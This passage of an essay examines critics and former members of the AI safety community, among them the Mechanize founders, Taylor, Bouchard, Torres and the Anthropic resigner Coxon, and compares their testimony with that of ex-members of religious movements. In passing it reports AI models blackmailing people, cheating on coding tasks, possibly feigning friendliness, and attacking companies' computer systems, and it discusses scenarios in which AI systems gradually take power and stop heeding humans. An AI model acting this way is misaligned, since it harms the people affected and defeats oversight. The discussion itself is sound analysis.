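In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book from outside the community's consensus. They also had a financial interest. They had left a forecasting organization to found Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor with AI, and stricter limits on AI would hurt its business. This is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims false, and people who earn a living from AI safety have an interest too.

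Barnett and his co-founders begin their essay with the evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that current training methods give AI systems alien preferences. The examples include a model that blackmailed people, one that cheated on coding tasks, and one that praised Hitler. Barnett and his co-founders answer that people do all of these things, and suggest that AI systems have picked up human drives. When critics point out that millions of people use friendly AI systems every day, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the friendliness may be an act. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. No observation could refute a theory if bad behavior confirms it and good behavior can't count against it.

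They then turned to the book's comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Evolution can change a brain only through the genes, which hold very little of what the brain eventually learns, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They thought a child's upbringing was a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

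They also denied that people will get only one chance to make a powerful AI safe. They argued that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world, and that AI systems should pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see problems and fix them.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered the demand for evidence by arguing that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so both sides would predict their absence today. And when researchers do produce the behavior in a laboratory, skeptics call the experiment artificial. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. This second reply is the stronger objection, because if AI systems have picked up human drives, they have presumably picked up ambition and selfishness too.

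The founders made a claim that events can test. They wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tests. Less than a year later, AI models had broken into real companies' computer systems. By the essay's own standard, unauthorized attacks on computers now count as a plausible risk, but a plan to kill everyone still has no precedent.

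None of this makes Mechanize's founders former believers. Matthew Barnett's past opinions are the easiest to trace, and he disputes that he ever converted. In 2023 he described how AI might go wrong without a sudden revolt. In his scenario, AI systems take over more and more work, people retire and hand over the real decisions, and the systems' values slowly drift until the systems stop listening to humans. He called this somewhat likely and very bad, though he put its chance below 50%. When a critic later contrasted that comment with his new company, Barnett replied that his views had changed on several questions, but less than the critic supposed, and that he still thought the scenario was the most likely way for things to go wrong. He had also argued publicly against slowing AI for years before he founded Mechanize, and he still considers himself an effective altruist in the ways that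 matter to him.

In explaining himself, Barnett made an objection that few people in AI safety make. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to seize power by force, and he would regard it as wrong if they did. But if they gained power through trade, legal rights and voluntary agreements, he thinks the outcome would probably be good, or at least neutral. This denies part of the basic case's final premise, that humanity's permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe however it happened. Someone who agrees with Barnett could accept every prediction in the basic case except violence and still welcome the result.

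The best reply is that lawful processes can also ruin people. One commenter imagined AI systems outcompeting all human economic efforts and coming to own everything, including all water rights, because nobody had cared enough to guarantee humans a minimum. Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be terrible, but he expected AI to create so much wealth that welfare, charity, investments and jobs such as childcare could easily support everyone. Whether everyone would actually be supported depends on who controls the wealth, and in his scenario that might not be humans by then.

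Some members of the community punished Barnett for this disagreement. An activist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor". Others defended him, and one pointed out that he could hardly betray a cause he had never really believed in. Most people in the discussion were polite, but other doubters will have learned that acting on their doubts could bring public attacks.

### Incentives, culture and morals

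Jessica Taylor, a more straightforward former insider, was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2017. In 2019 she published *The AI Timelines Scam*, which argues that predictions of imminent AGI bring money and attention to AI companies and safety nonprofits alike, so people will make them whether or not they are sound. Her historical example was Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which drew lavish funding with promises about AI that it didn't keep. She also described a claim that outsiders can't check: AGI will come soon, and the reasons for thinking so must stay secret because they would help people build it.

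Taylor's objection is one of degree, and it needed some inside experience, because outsiders rarely hear an organization explain that its best evidence is secret. Its weakness is that incentives can favor either early or late dates for AGI. Yudkowsky later accused the community's moderates of choosing late dates to look respectable to funders. Fast progress since 2019 has also weakened the suspicion that people expected AGI soon mainly because it paid, though they may have had poor motives and still been closer to the truth.

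Yarrow Bouchard's complaint is about how the focus on AGI changed effective altruism. Bouchard felt at home in the movement from about 2015 to 2017 or 2018, when it was mostly about global poverty, then animals, with AGI at the margins. By early 2025, Bouchard thought AGI had taken over the movement and strongly disagreed that it was near. Bouchard's many other grievances included sexual harassment, racism, LessWrong's jargon and culture, and members who believed they were exceptionally wise.

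Bouchard describes one way a group might come to accept a weak premise. Somebody writes an original blog post, other people repeat it, and soon the community treats it like a scientific finding that has survived twenty years of testing. Bouchard thought many of these ideas probably had something in them, but that they became conventional wisdom before anyone had examined them properly. Bouchard was an unhappy participant and gives no count of how often this happens, but the description fits Carlsmith's remark about how little direct attention the arguments for scheming had received.

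Bouchard left a version of effective altruism but never claims to have accepted the case for AI risk, so this is not an exit from AI safety. Bouchard also remained partly involved in the discussion, encouraging another member in late 2025 to share the Mechanize essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and defending it there on the ground that so many people in the community believed Yudkowsky and Soares. AI has continued to improve quickly since early 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. These developments make a confident prediction against near-term AGI harder to defend, though solving mathematical problems is not the same as doing most of what people can.

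Émile Torres, a philosopher who once wrote in support of longtermism, broke with it on moral and political grounds. If the far future could contain astronomical numbers of people, protecting it can seem to justify almost any harm to people alive today. Torres considers this reasoning dangerous, and sees the hope that AGI will bring utopia and the fear that it will kill everyone as products of the same set of ideologies.

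Torres's criticism doesn't depend on AI being safe. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru urged researchers to stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems with limited, well-defined purposes that engineers can test. Longtermists can reply that extinction would also be a disaster for everyone now alive, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend on counting future people. Torres's criticism is therefore much stronger against the movement's values than against the five premises.

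### How much of it was new

For each critique, the table shows which premise the critic denies, whether an insider had already published the point, and whether making it required knowledge that only a member would have.

| Critic | Standing, by their own account | Premise denied | Already published by an insider? | Needed a member's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2010 | Adviser, never a believer | Misalignment, and sudden takeoff as part of catastrophe | Partly; Hanson had disputed sudden takeoff in 2008 | No |
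| Forum writer, 2019 | Lapsed sympathizer | Goals | Yes on language; no on the writer's own motives | No, but it took a former believer |
| Taylor, 2019 | Former staff member | Capability, as to date | Unclear | Partly |
| Belrose and Pope, 2024 | Pope an insider; Belrose unstated | Power-seeking, through scheming | Their parody seems to be new | No |
| Bouchard, 2025 | Estranged from effective altruism | Capability, as to date | Yes | Only for the complaints about culture |
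| Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | No loss of belief claimed | Misalignment and catastrophe | Mostly, by Garfinkel, Grace and MacAskill | No |
| Torres | Former longtermist | None | Partly, by Cremer and Kemp | Partly |

The people who clearly left or stopped believing raised hardly any new objections to the premises of AI risk arguments. The most original objection, the parody of the counting argument, came from a pair that includes a self-described insider, and anyone who understood neural networks could have thought of it. Former members and lapsed sympathizers mostly added observations about how people come to believe the arguments and keep believing them. They describe the appeal of cosmic significance, the pull of funding, evidence that stays secret, and blog posts that become accepted as fact. An outsider could suspect all of these but would find them hard to document.

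We can't safely infer that people who leave have no new objections. These critics mostly wrote on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or their own blogs, for readers who already knew the debate. People who left and never thought about the subject again won't appear in any such table, and we don't know what they would have said. The seven critiques are also too few, and too deliberately chosen, to support percentages.

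### Leaving because the danger seems greater

Coxon left Anthropic for the opposite reason. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, most of that time at OpenAI, and had been at Anthropic for four months. In his announcement, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity within this decade.

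He objected to how the companies behave. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake for civilization. Anthropic's staff had, in his view, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead.

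Coxon did not deny any of the five premises. His objection was about strategy, and prominent colleagues who stayed agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. As an insider, Coxon added a report that many executives and senior researchers express their fears in private but tone them down in public. People say that skeptics in AI safety keep quiet about their doubts in the same way.

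Coxon's departure is better evidence of sincerity than most resignations because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. People often suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful, but he gained nothing from raising Anthropic's value. He did still have equity in OpenAI. Giving up money shows that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right, and the same is true of a skeptic who leaves a well-paid job in AI safety.

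Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The most obvious explanation is that people grow more worried as they learn more about the systems, but it could also be that less worried employees tend to leave sooner, or that a company founded on these fears promotes people who share them. Nobody has published the records of what employees believed when they arrived that we would need to tell these explanations apart. Departures like Coxon's weaken the pattern, since each removes a very worried person.

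Shocks can also make doubters who stay in the community more worried. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a participant in effective altruism and AI safety published *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* on the Effective Altruism Forum. This person had read Yudkowsky's warnings in 2022 and found them intellectually convincing, but until the attack had doubted deep down that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. Surveys taken before and after the attack would have shown one more alarmed member even if nobody had joined or left.

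Worried employees can also object without resigning. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon chose exit but asked the researchers who remained to consider using voice, by demanding different conditions. Worried employees have an advantage that skeptics inside AI safety organizations lack, because a company can slow down and still be an AI company.

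## Comparison cases: ex-members of religions and self-selected experts

Former members of the AI safety community have published too few accounts to show how reliable such accounts usually are. Religious movements have far more ex-members, and since the 1970s sociologists have argued about how far to trust their accounts. Philosophy provides a comparison for agreement among experts, because one of its specialties attracts people who hold a belief that most other philosophers reject. These comparisons concern selection and testimony. They don't imply that AI safety is a religion, and they can't show whether its claims about AI are true.

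### The case against trusting ex-members

Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist who had studied minority religions for more than forty years, took the strictest view in *Apostates and New Religious Movements* (1994). He observed that someone who suddenly joins a demanding religion and later denounces it has to explain both decisions and usually blames the group for them. The typical story is that the convert was lonely or depressed, the members won him over with false promises, and he left when he came to his senses. This story excuses him, helps him rejoin ordinary society and gives newspapers something to print. Wilson concluded that neither sociologists nor courts could readily treat such a person as a reliable source.

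David Bromley, an American sociologist, put more weight on the audience for a former member's account. He and Anson Shupe studied what they called "atrocity stories" about the Unification Church (the "Moonies"). They argued that a movement's opponents need such stories to justify acting against it. In 1998 Bromley distinguished three kinds of people who leave organizations. A defector leaves one that society broadly trusts, a whistleblower leaves one whose conduct is in dispute, and an apostate leaves one that many people consider dangerous. The apostate works out his story with the group's organized opponents, who want an eyewitness.

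*The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) describes how these ideas became a rule against using ex-members as sources at all. In 1979 Bromley, Shupe and a colleague had written that it did not matter whether the stories were true. That is a reasonable way to study the stories' effects, but it does not test their accuracy, and many later sociologists dismissed the stories anyway. A few objected. Robert Balch wondered whether the Watergate reporters would have broken their story if they had treated the government the way Bromley and Shupe treated cults. Lewis Carter thought moderate ex-members could combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's detachment, and Bromley accepted that some of them might.

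### How people left affects what they say

In the 1970s some parents hired "deprogrammers", who confined young converts, often by force, and argued with them until they gave up their new religion. In March 1975, after three nights of this, Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna devotee, signed a prepared statement saying she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. She rejoined that December and said she had signed under duress.

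Trudy Solomon's 1981 survey of about 100 former Unification Church members found that those who had more contact with deprogrammers and other opponents of cults were more negative about the church. A later survey of 154 former members of controversial religious movements found the same. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* reports on 66 former members an average of 3.8 years after they left. About a third had had serious emotional problems after leaving, but most still felt a notable loyalty to the church and its beliefs. Those who had gone through deprogramming were more negative and had pressured other members into leaving.

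In the early 1980s, Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left one of three controversial movements without any deprogramming. About two-thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and only about 9% felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them.

The correlation between bitterness and contact with the movements' opponents could appear even if those opponents changed nobody's story, because people who leave in anger have more reason to seek them out. Deprogramming is better evidence of influence because families usually arranged it against the convert's wishes. But parents may have hired deprogrammers mostly when a group was treating their child badly, which could also explain the bitterness.

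How researchers find ex-members can add another bias. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* compares 50 current and former members of religious cults, all of whom had contacted the researchers about deprogramming. People who had drifted away and thought no more about it would not have been in the sample.

The same people are mostly missing from public debate. Chryssides points out in *Moving Out* that the hostile "career apostate", who writes and gives interviews about the experience, gets the most attention but is only one of several types of ex-member. According to Bitter Winter, a magazine hostile to anti-cult campaigners, some career apostates earn a significant part of their income from books and lectures.

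Public accounts by leavers could be misleading even if every one were true. Of 1,000 leavers like those Wright interviewed, about 90 would feel duped. Suppose that a fifth of those 90 went public, but only 1% of the other 910 did (both rates are invented). People who felt duped would then give 18 public accounts and everyone else about 9, so two-thirds of the accounts would come from 9% of the leavers.

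AI safety has nothing like deprogramming, and most people who leave can do so quietly. But as with religions, the people who write about leaving don't represent everyone who leaves. Someone who left because of burnout or a better salary has little to publish, while someone who found a flaw in the argument might write an essay about it. Published accounts could therefore make doubt look like a more common reason for leaving than it is.

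Audiences could also influence what critics emphasize. A former member who attacks the case for AI risk will find receptive readers among people who build AI or dislike effective altruism. A researcher who resigns from an AI company because they think it is reckless will find receptive readers in the AI safety community. Both would probably dwell on what their new readers most want to hear. Under Bromley's scheme, the researcher would be a whistleblower and the former member might be an apostate, but these labels describe each critic's audience and are not evidence of which critic is right.

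### Checking the accounts

Benjamin Zablocki tested ex-members' reliability in a 1996 study instead of inferring it from their motives. He compared 105 people who had left religious communities with 176 who still believed and 109 members of nonreligious communes. The leavers' answers were as consistent as those of the other two groups, and Zablocki judged their accounts about as accurate as the believers' accounts.

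Zablocki's results are good evidence against treating leavers as a special class of unreliable witness. They don't show that either group was very accurate, since a person can repeat the same false story consistently for years. Zablocki also studied ordinary members of communities, so his results are less informative about the few who go on television, who were the people Wilson was most worried about.

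Kent and Swanson used court cases to test Wilson's claim. One was a British custody dispute over the child of a woman in the Children of God, a sect also known as The Family. The judge, Alan Ward, knew that some ex-members were campaigning to destroy the group and expected them to distort the truth. He thought one very angry witness was making things sound as bad as she could, but that they were still bad after he allowed for this. Another witness's account of her exorcism made him begin to doubt that it could all be true. He later read what seemed to be the group's own transcript of the event and found that she had understated what happened.

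Ward, the judge, did not believe every ex-member. One testified so emotionally that Ward looked for corroboration. But he repeatedly caught the group's current members lying, and found that the group had taught them it was acceptable to deceive outsiders to protect its work.

In the other case, a couple who had spent 17 years in the Gentle Wind Project, a spiritual healing group in Maine, wrote online that the group had never properly tested the healing instruments it sold. The group sued them, and its leaders settled in 2006. That year, in a separate case brought by the state, the leaders also accepted a court order barring them from claiming the instruments had passed scientific tests.

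Kent and Swanson also defend an account that Bromley and Shupe had dismissed, an attack on Mormonism published in 1875 by Ann-Eliza Young, a former wife of the Mormon leader Brigham Young. Modern historians still cite it, and one agreed with her about an 1856 migration in which at least 220 people died pulling handcarts to Utah. The most notorious fraud of the period, Maria Monk's tale of life in a convent, was fiction by someone who had never belonged to one.

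Because Wilson's rule had no exceptions, a single reliable ex-member is enough to refute it. But two court cases and one memoir can't show that ex-members are usually more truthful than current members, and Kent and Swanson chose the examples. Kent is also a party to the dispute, since other sociologists had criticized him for relying on former Scientologists. Wilson's side had interests too, as Scientology published his statement. A sensible rule is Ward's, which was to listen to everyone and check what they said against documents and other witnesses.

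Readers don't need to trust former members of the AI safety community to assess much of what they write, because it is argument. If counting the possible goals of an AI gives no reason to expect bad ones, that is true whether a former member or a stranger points it out, and whether or not the critic needs self-justification. Trust matters when a critic reports events or motives, for example that reviewers were afraid of offending a donor. Emails, drafts and other people's memories can support or undermine those reports, as the sect's transcript did.

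The same caution should apply to people who stay. In earlier work, Wilson argued that converts also learn to describe their conversion in the terms their group prefers. In a community that admires careful reasoning, a member has an incentive to say that arguments persuaded her, and may come to remember it that way, even if she joined mostly because she liked the people. Ward's low opinion of current members doesn't apply to AI safety, though, because he was judging a sect that taught deception, and nothing comparable is known about AI safety.

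### Philosophers who study God

Testimony from former members can't explain why the people who remain agree with each other. Philosophy of religion is a useful comparison because its specialists have studied the arguments for God more closely than other philosophers have, and have reached a very different conclusion.

In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers survey, which asked philosophers at leading departments about God and many other topics. About 15% of the 931 respondents accepted theism or leaned toward it, compared with about 72% of the 50 or so specialists in philosophy of religion. The 2020 edition again found a large gap.

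As with Field's survey of AI researchers, the gap could come from the arguments persuading specialists or from believers choosing the specialty.

In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* (2013), Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols argued that the field was too partisan, too polemical and too narrow, and that its members too often judged work by religious standards instead of philosophical ones. They blamed unconscious biases and the influence of religious groups on their members. A philosopher whose family and friends share a faith has a lot to lose by abandoning it, and might underestimate objections to it.

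Bias of this kind is separate from selection. A field could attract mostly believers who then weigh every argument fairly, or it could recruit believers and skeptics evenly and then pressure newcomers to conform. To tell which has happened, researchers have to ask what people believed before they joined.

In a survey published in 2018 as *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views*, Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion open-ended questions about why they had entered the field and how their beliefs had changed since. Many named their own faith as a reason for entering, and most had been believers before they studied the subject. Some had changed their minds, moving away from theism somewhat more often than toward it.

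The table shows why this information matters. It uses invented figures for three fields of 100 specialists each, and a survey of current beliefs would give the same result in all three.

| What produced the agreement | Theists on entry | Became theists | Stopped being theists | Theists now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 15 | 57 | 0 | 72 |
| Selection | 72 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Selection, partly offset by the arguments | 80 | 4 | 12 | 72 |

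If the specialists had entered with the same beliefs as other philosophers, the arguments would have had to convert 57 of the 85 who were not theists. De Cruz found nothing close to that many conversions. Her results look most like the bottom row, where belief brings people into the field and studying the subject slightly reduces belief. Specialists can therefore largely agree on a view even when the arguments, on balance, move people away from it.

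Her evidence is limited because philosophers chose whether to answer, and those who did were recalling beliefs from years earlier. People who lost their faith and then switched to another specialty were less likely to be in the sample, so her results may undercount those who stopped believing. Selection also doesn't show that the specialists are mistaken about God. Other philosophers are a selected group too, since some religious people may avoid a profession made up mostly of atheists.

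AI safety resembles this field in that its researchers worry much more about catastrophe than other AI experts do. Researchers could follow new fellows from the day they join and ask them the questions De Cruz asked philosophers.

The timing of the first question would matter more than it did for De Cruz. Many philosophers of religion acquired their faith in childhood, well before they read any philosophical arguments for it, but most people in AI safety probably encountered the arguments first, were persuaded, and then joined. A survey on their first day would record them as believers on entry, so persuasion would be mistaken for self-selection. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask people before they had heard the arguments, for example at the start of an introductory university course on AI.

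The two fields also differ in their evidence. Arguments about God rest on facts that change slowly, so a philosopher who changes her mind is usually reconsidering familiar arguments, whereas AI researchers see new systems every few months. If safety researchers became more worried over five years, they might be responding to what the systems had done, and a study would need a comparison group outside the field to distinguish that explanation from social pressure.

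### A flood that never came

Evaporative cooling occurs when a shock drives out a group's doubters and leaves it more extreme. One example comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages through her handwriting. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither arrived, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided doing. Festinger used the case to introduce his theory of cognitive dissonance.

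In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checked this story against the researchers' notes in newly unsealed archives and concluded that every major claim in the book was false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a physician and leading member, had published the prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of Martin's teachings. The notes describe members pressing five teenage boys to accept that they were among the chosen few.

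The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message that became the book's climax only after this announcement. In it, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

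The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers, who filled 24 volumes with her teachings, none of which contains a defense of the failed prophecy.

Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in aliens and psychic messages, and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted." Kelly treats this suggestion as backing down, but it also looks like an attempt to rescue the prediction by changing its meaning, as dissonance theory would lead one to expect. Kelly replies that, by the psychologists' own standard, only continued belief in the specific prophecy should count. Ryan Whalen, who covered the paper in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, credited Kelly with exposing serious ethical breaches. In a passage quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some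 sort of research fraud?* (2025), Whalen also noted that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older view.

Evidence from other groups supports Kelly more than it supports the book. He cites studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed prophecies did not lead to a wave of recruiting and in several cases hurt recruitment. In the comments on *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Paul Crowley had quoted a 2011 *Slate* article that reached a similar conclusion. The article added that most of the groups in follow-up studies had adjusted their beliefs only slightly.

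Scholars who thought religious groups usually survive failed prophecies may have been misled by survivorship bias, because a group that collapses leaves nobody to study. Kelly checked five cases that one influential review had cited as survivals. Two groups had disintegrated immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and nobody could verify what had happened to another.

This leaves little historical support for evaporative cooling. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* relies on Martin's group for the claim that relatively skeptical members leave first, and the book contains examples. Manya, a new follower, went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back, and several others left before the final deadline. But skeptics matter in Yudkowsky's argument because they had been restraining the fanatics, and a new arrival can't have restrained them much.

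The evidence is weaker for the claim that those who remain become more extreme, because no lasting core remained. Both cognitive dissonance and evaporative cooling were meant to explain a surge of fervor that may never have happened. The group was also a poor test because several of its most encouraging members were researchers who did not intend to leave during the study. Yudkowsky's mechanism could still operate in other groups, but its remaining support is its logic and his other anecdotes.

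Kelly's findings remove one popular reason to expect that a failed forecast would make people in AI safety more fervent. If powerful AI took decades longer to arrive than they expected, they might simply lose interest. Martin's group is a weak guide, however, because it had a few dozen followers, one prophet and one date. AI safety has more than a thousand full-time workers, whose forecasts are probabilities spread over many years. No single date could prove them all wrong, so a sudden collapse is less likely, but members could leave a few at a time as each expected date passed.
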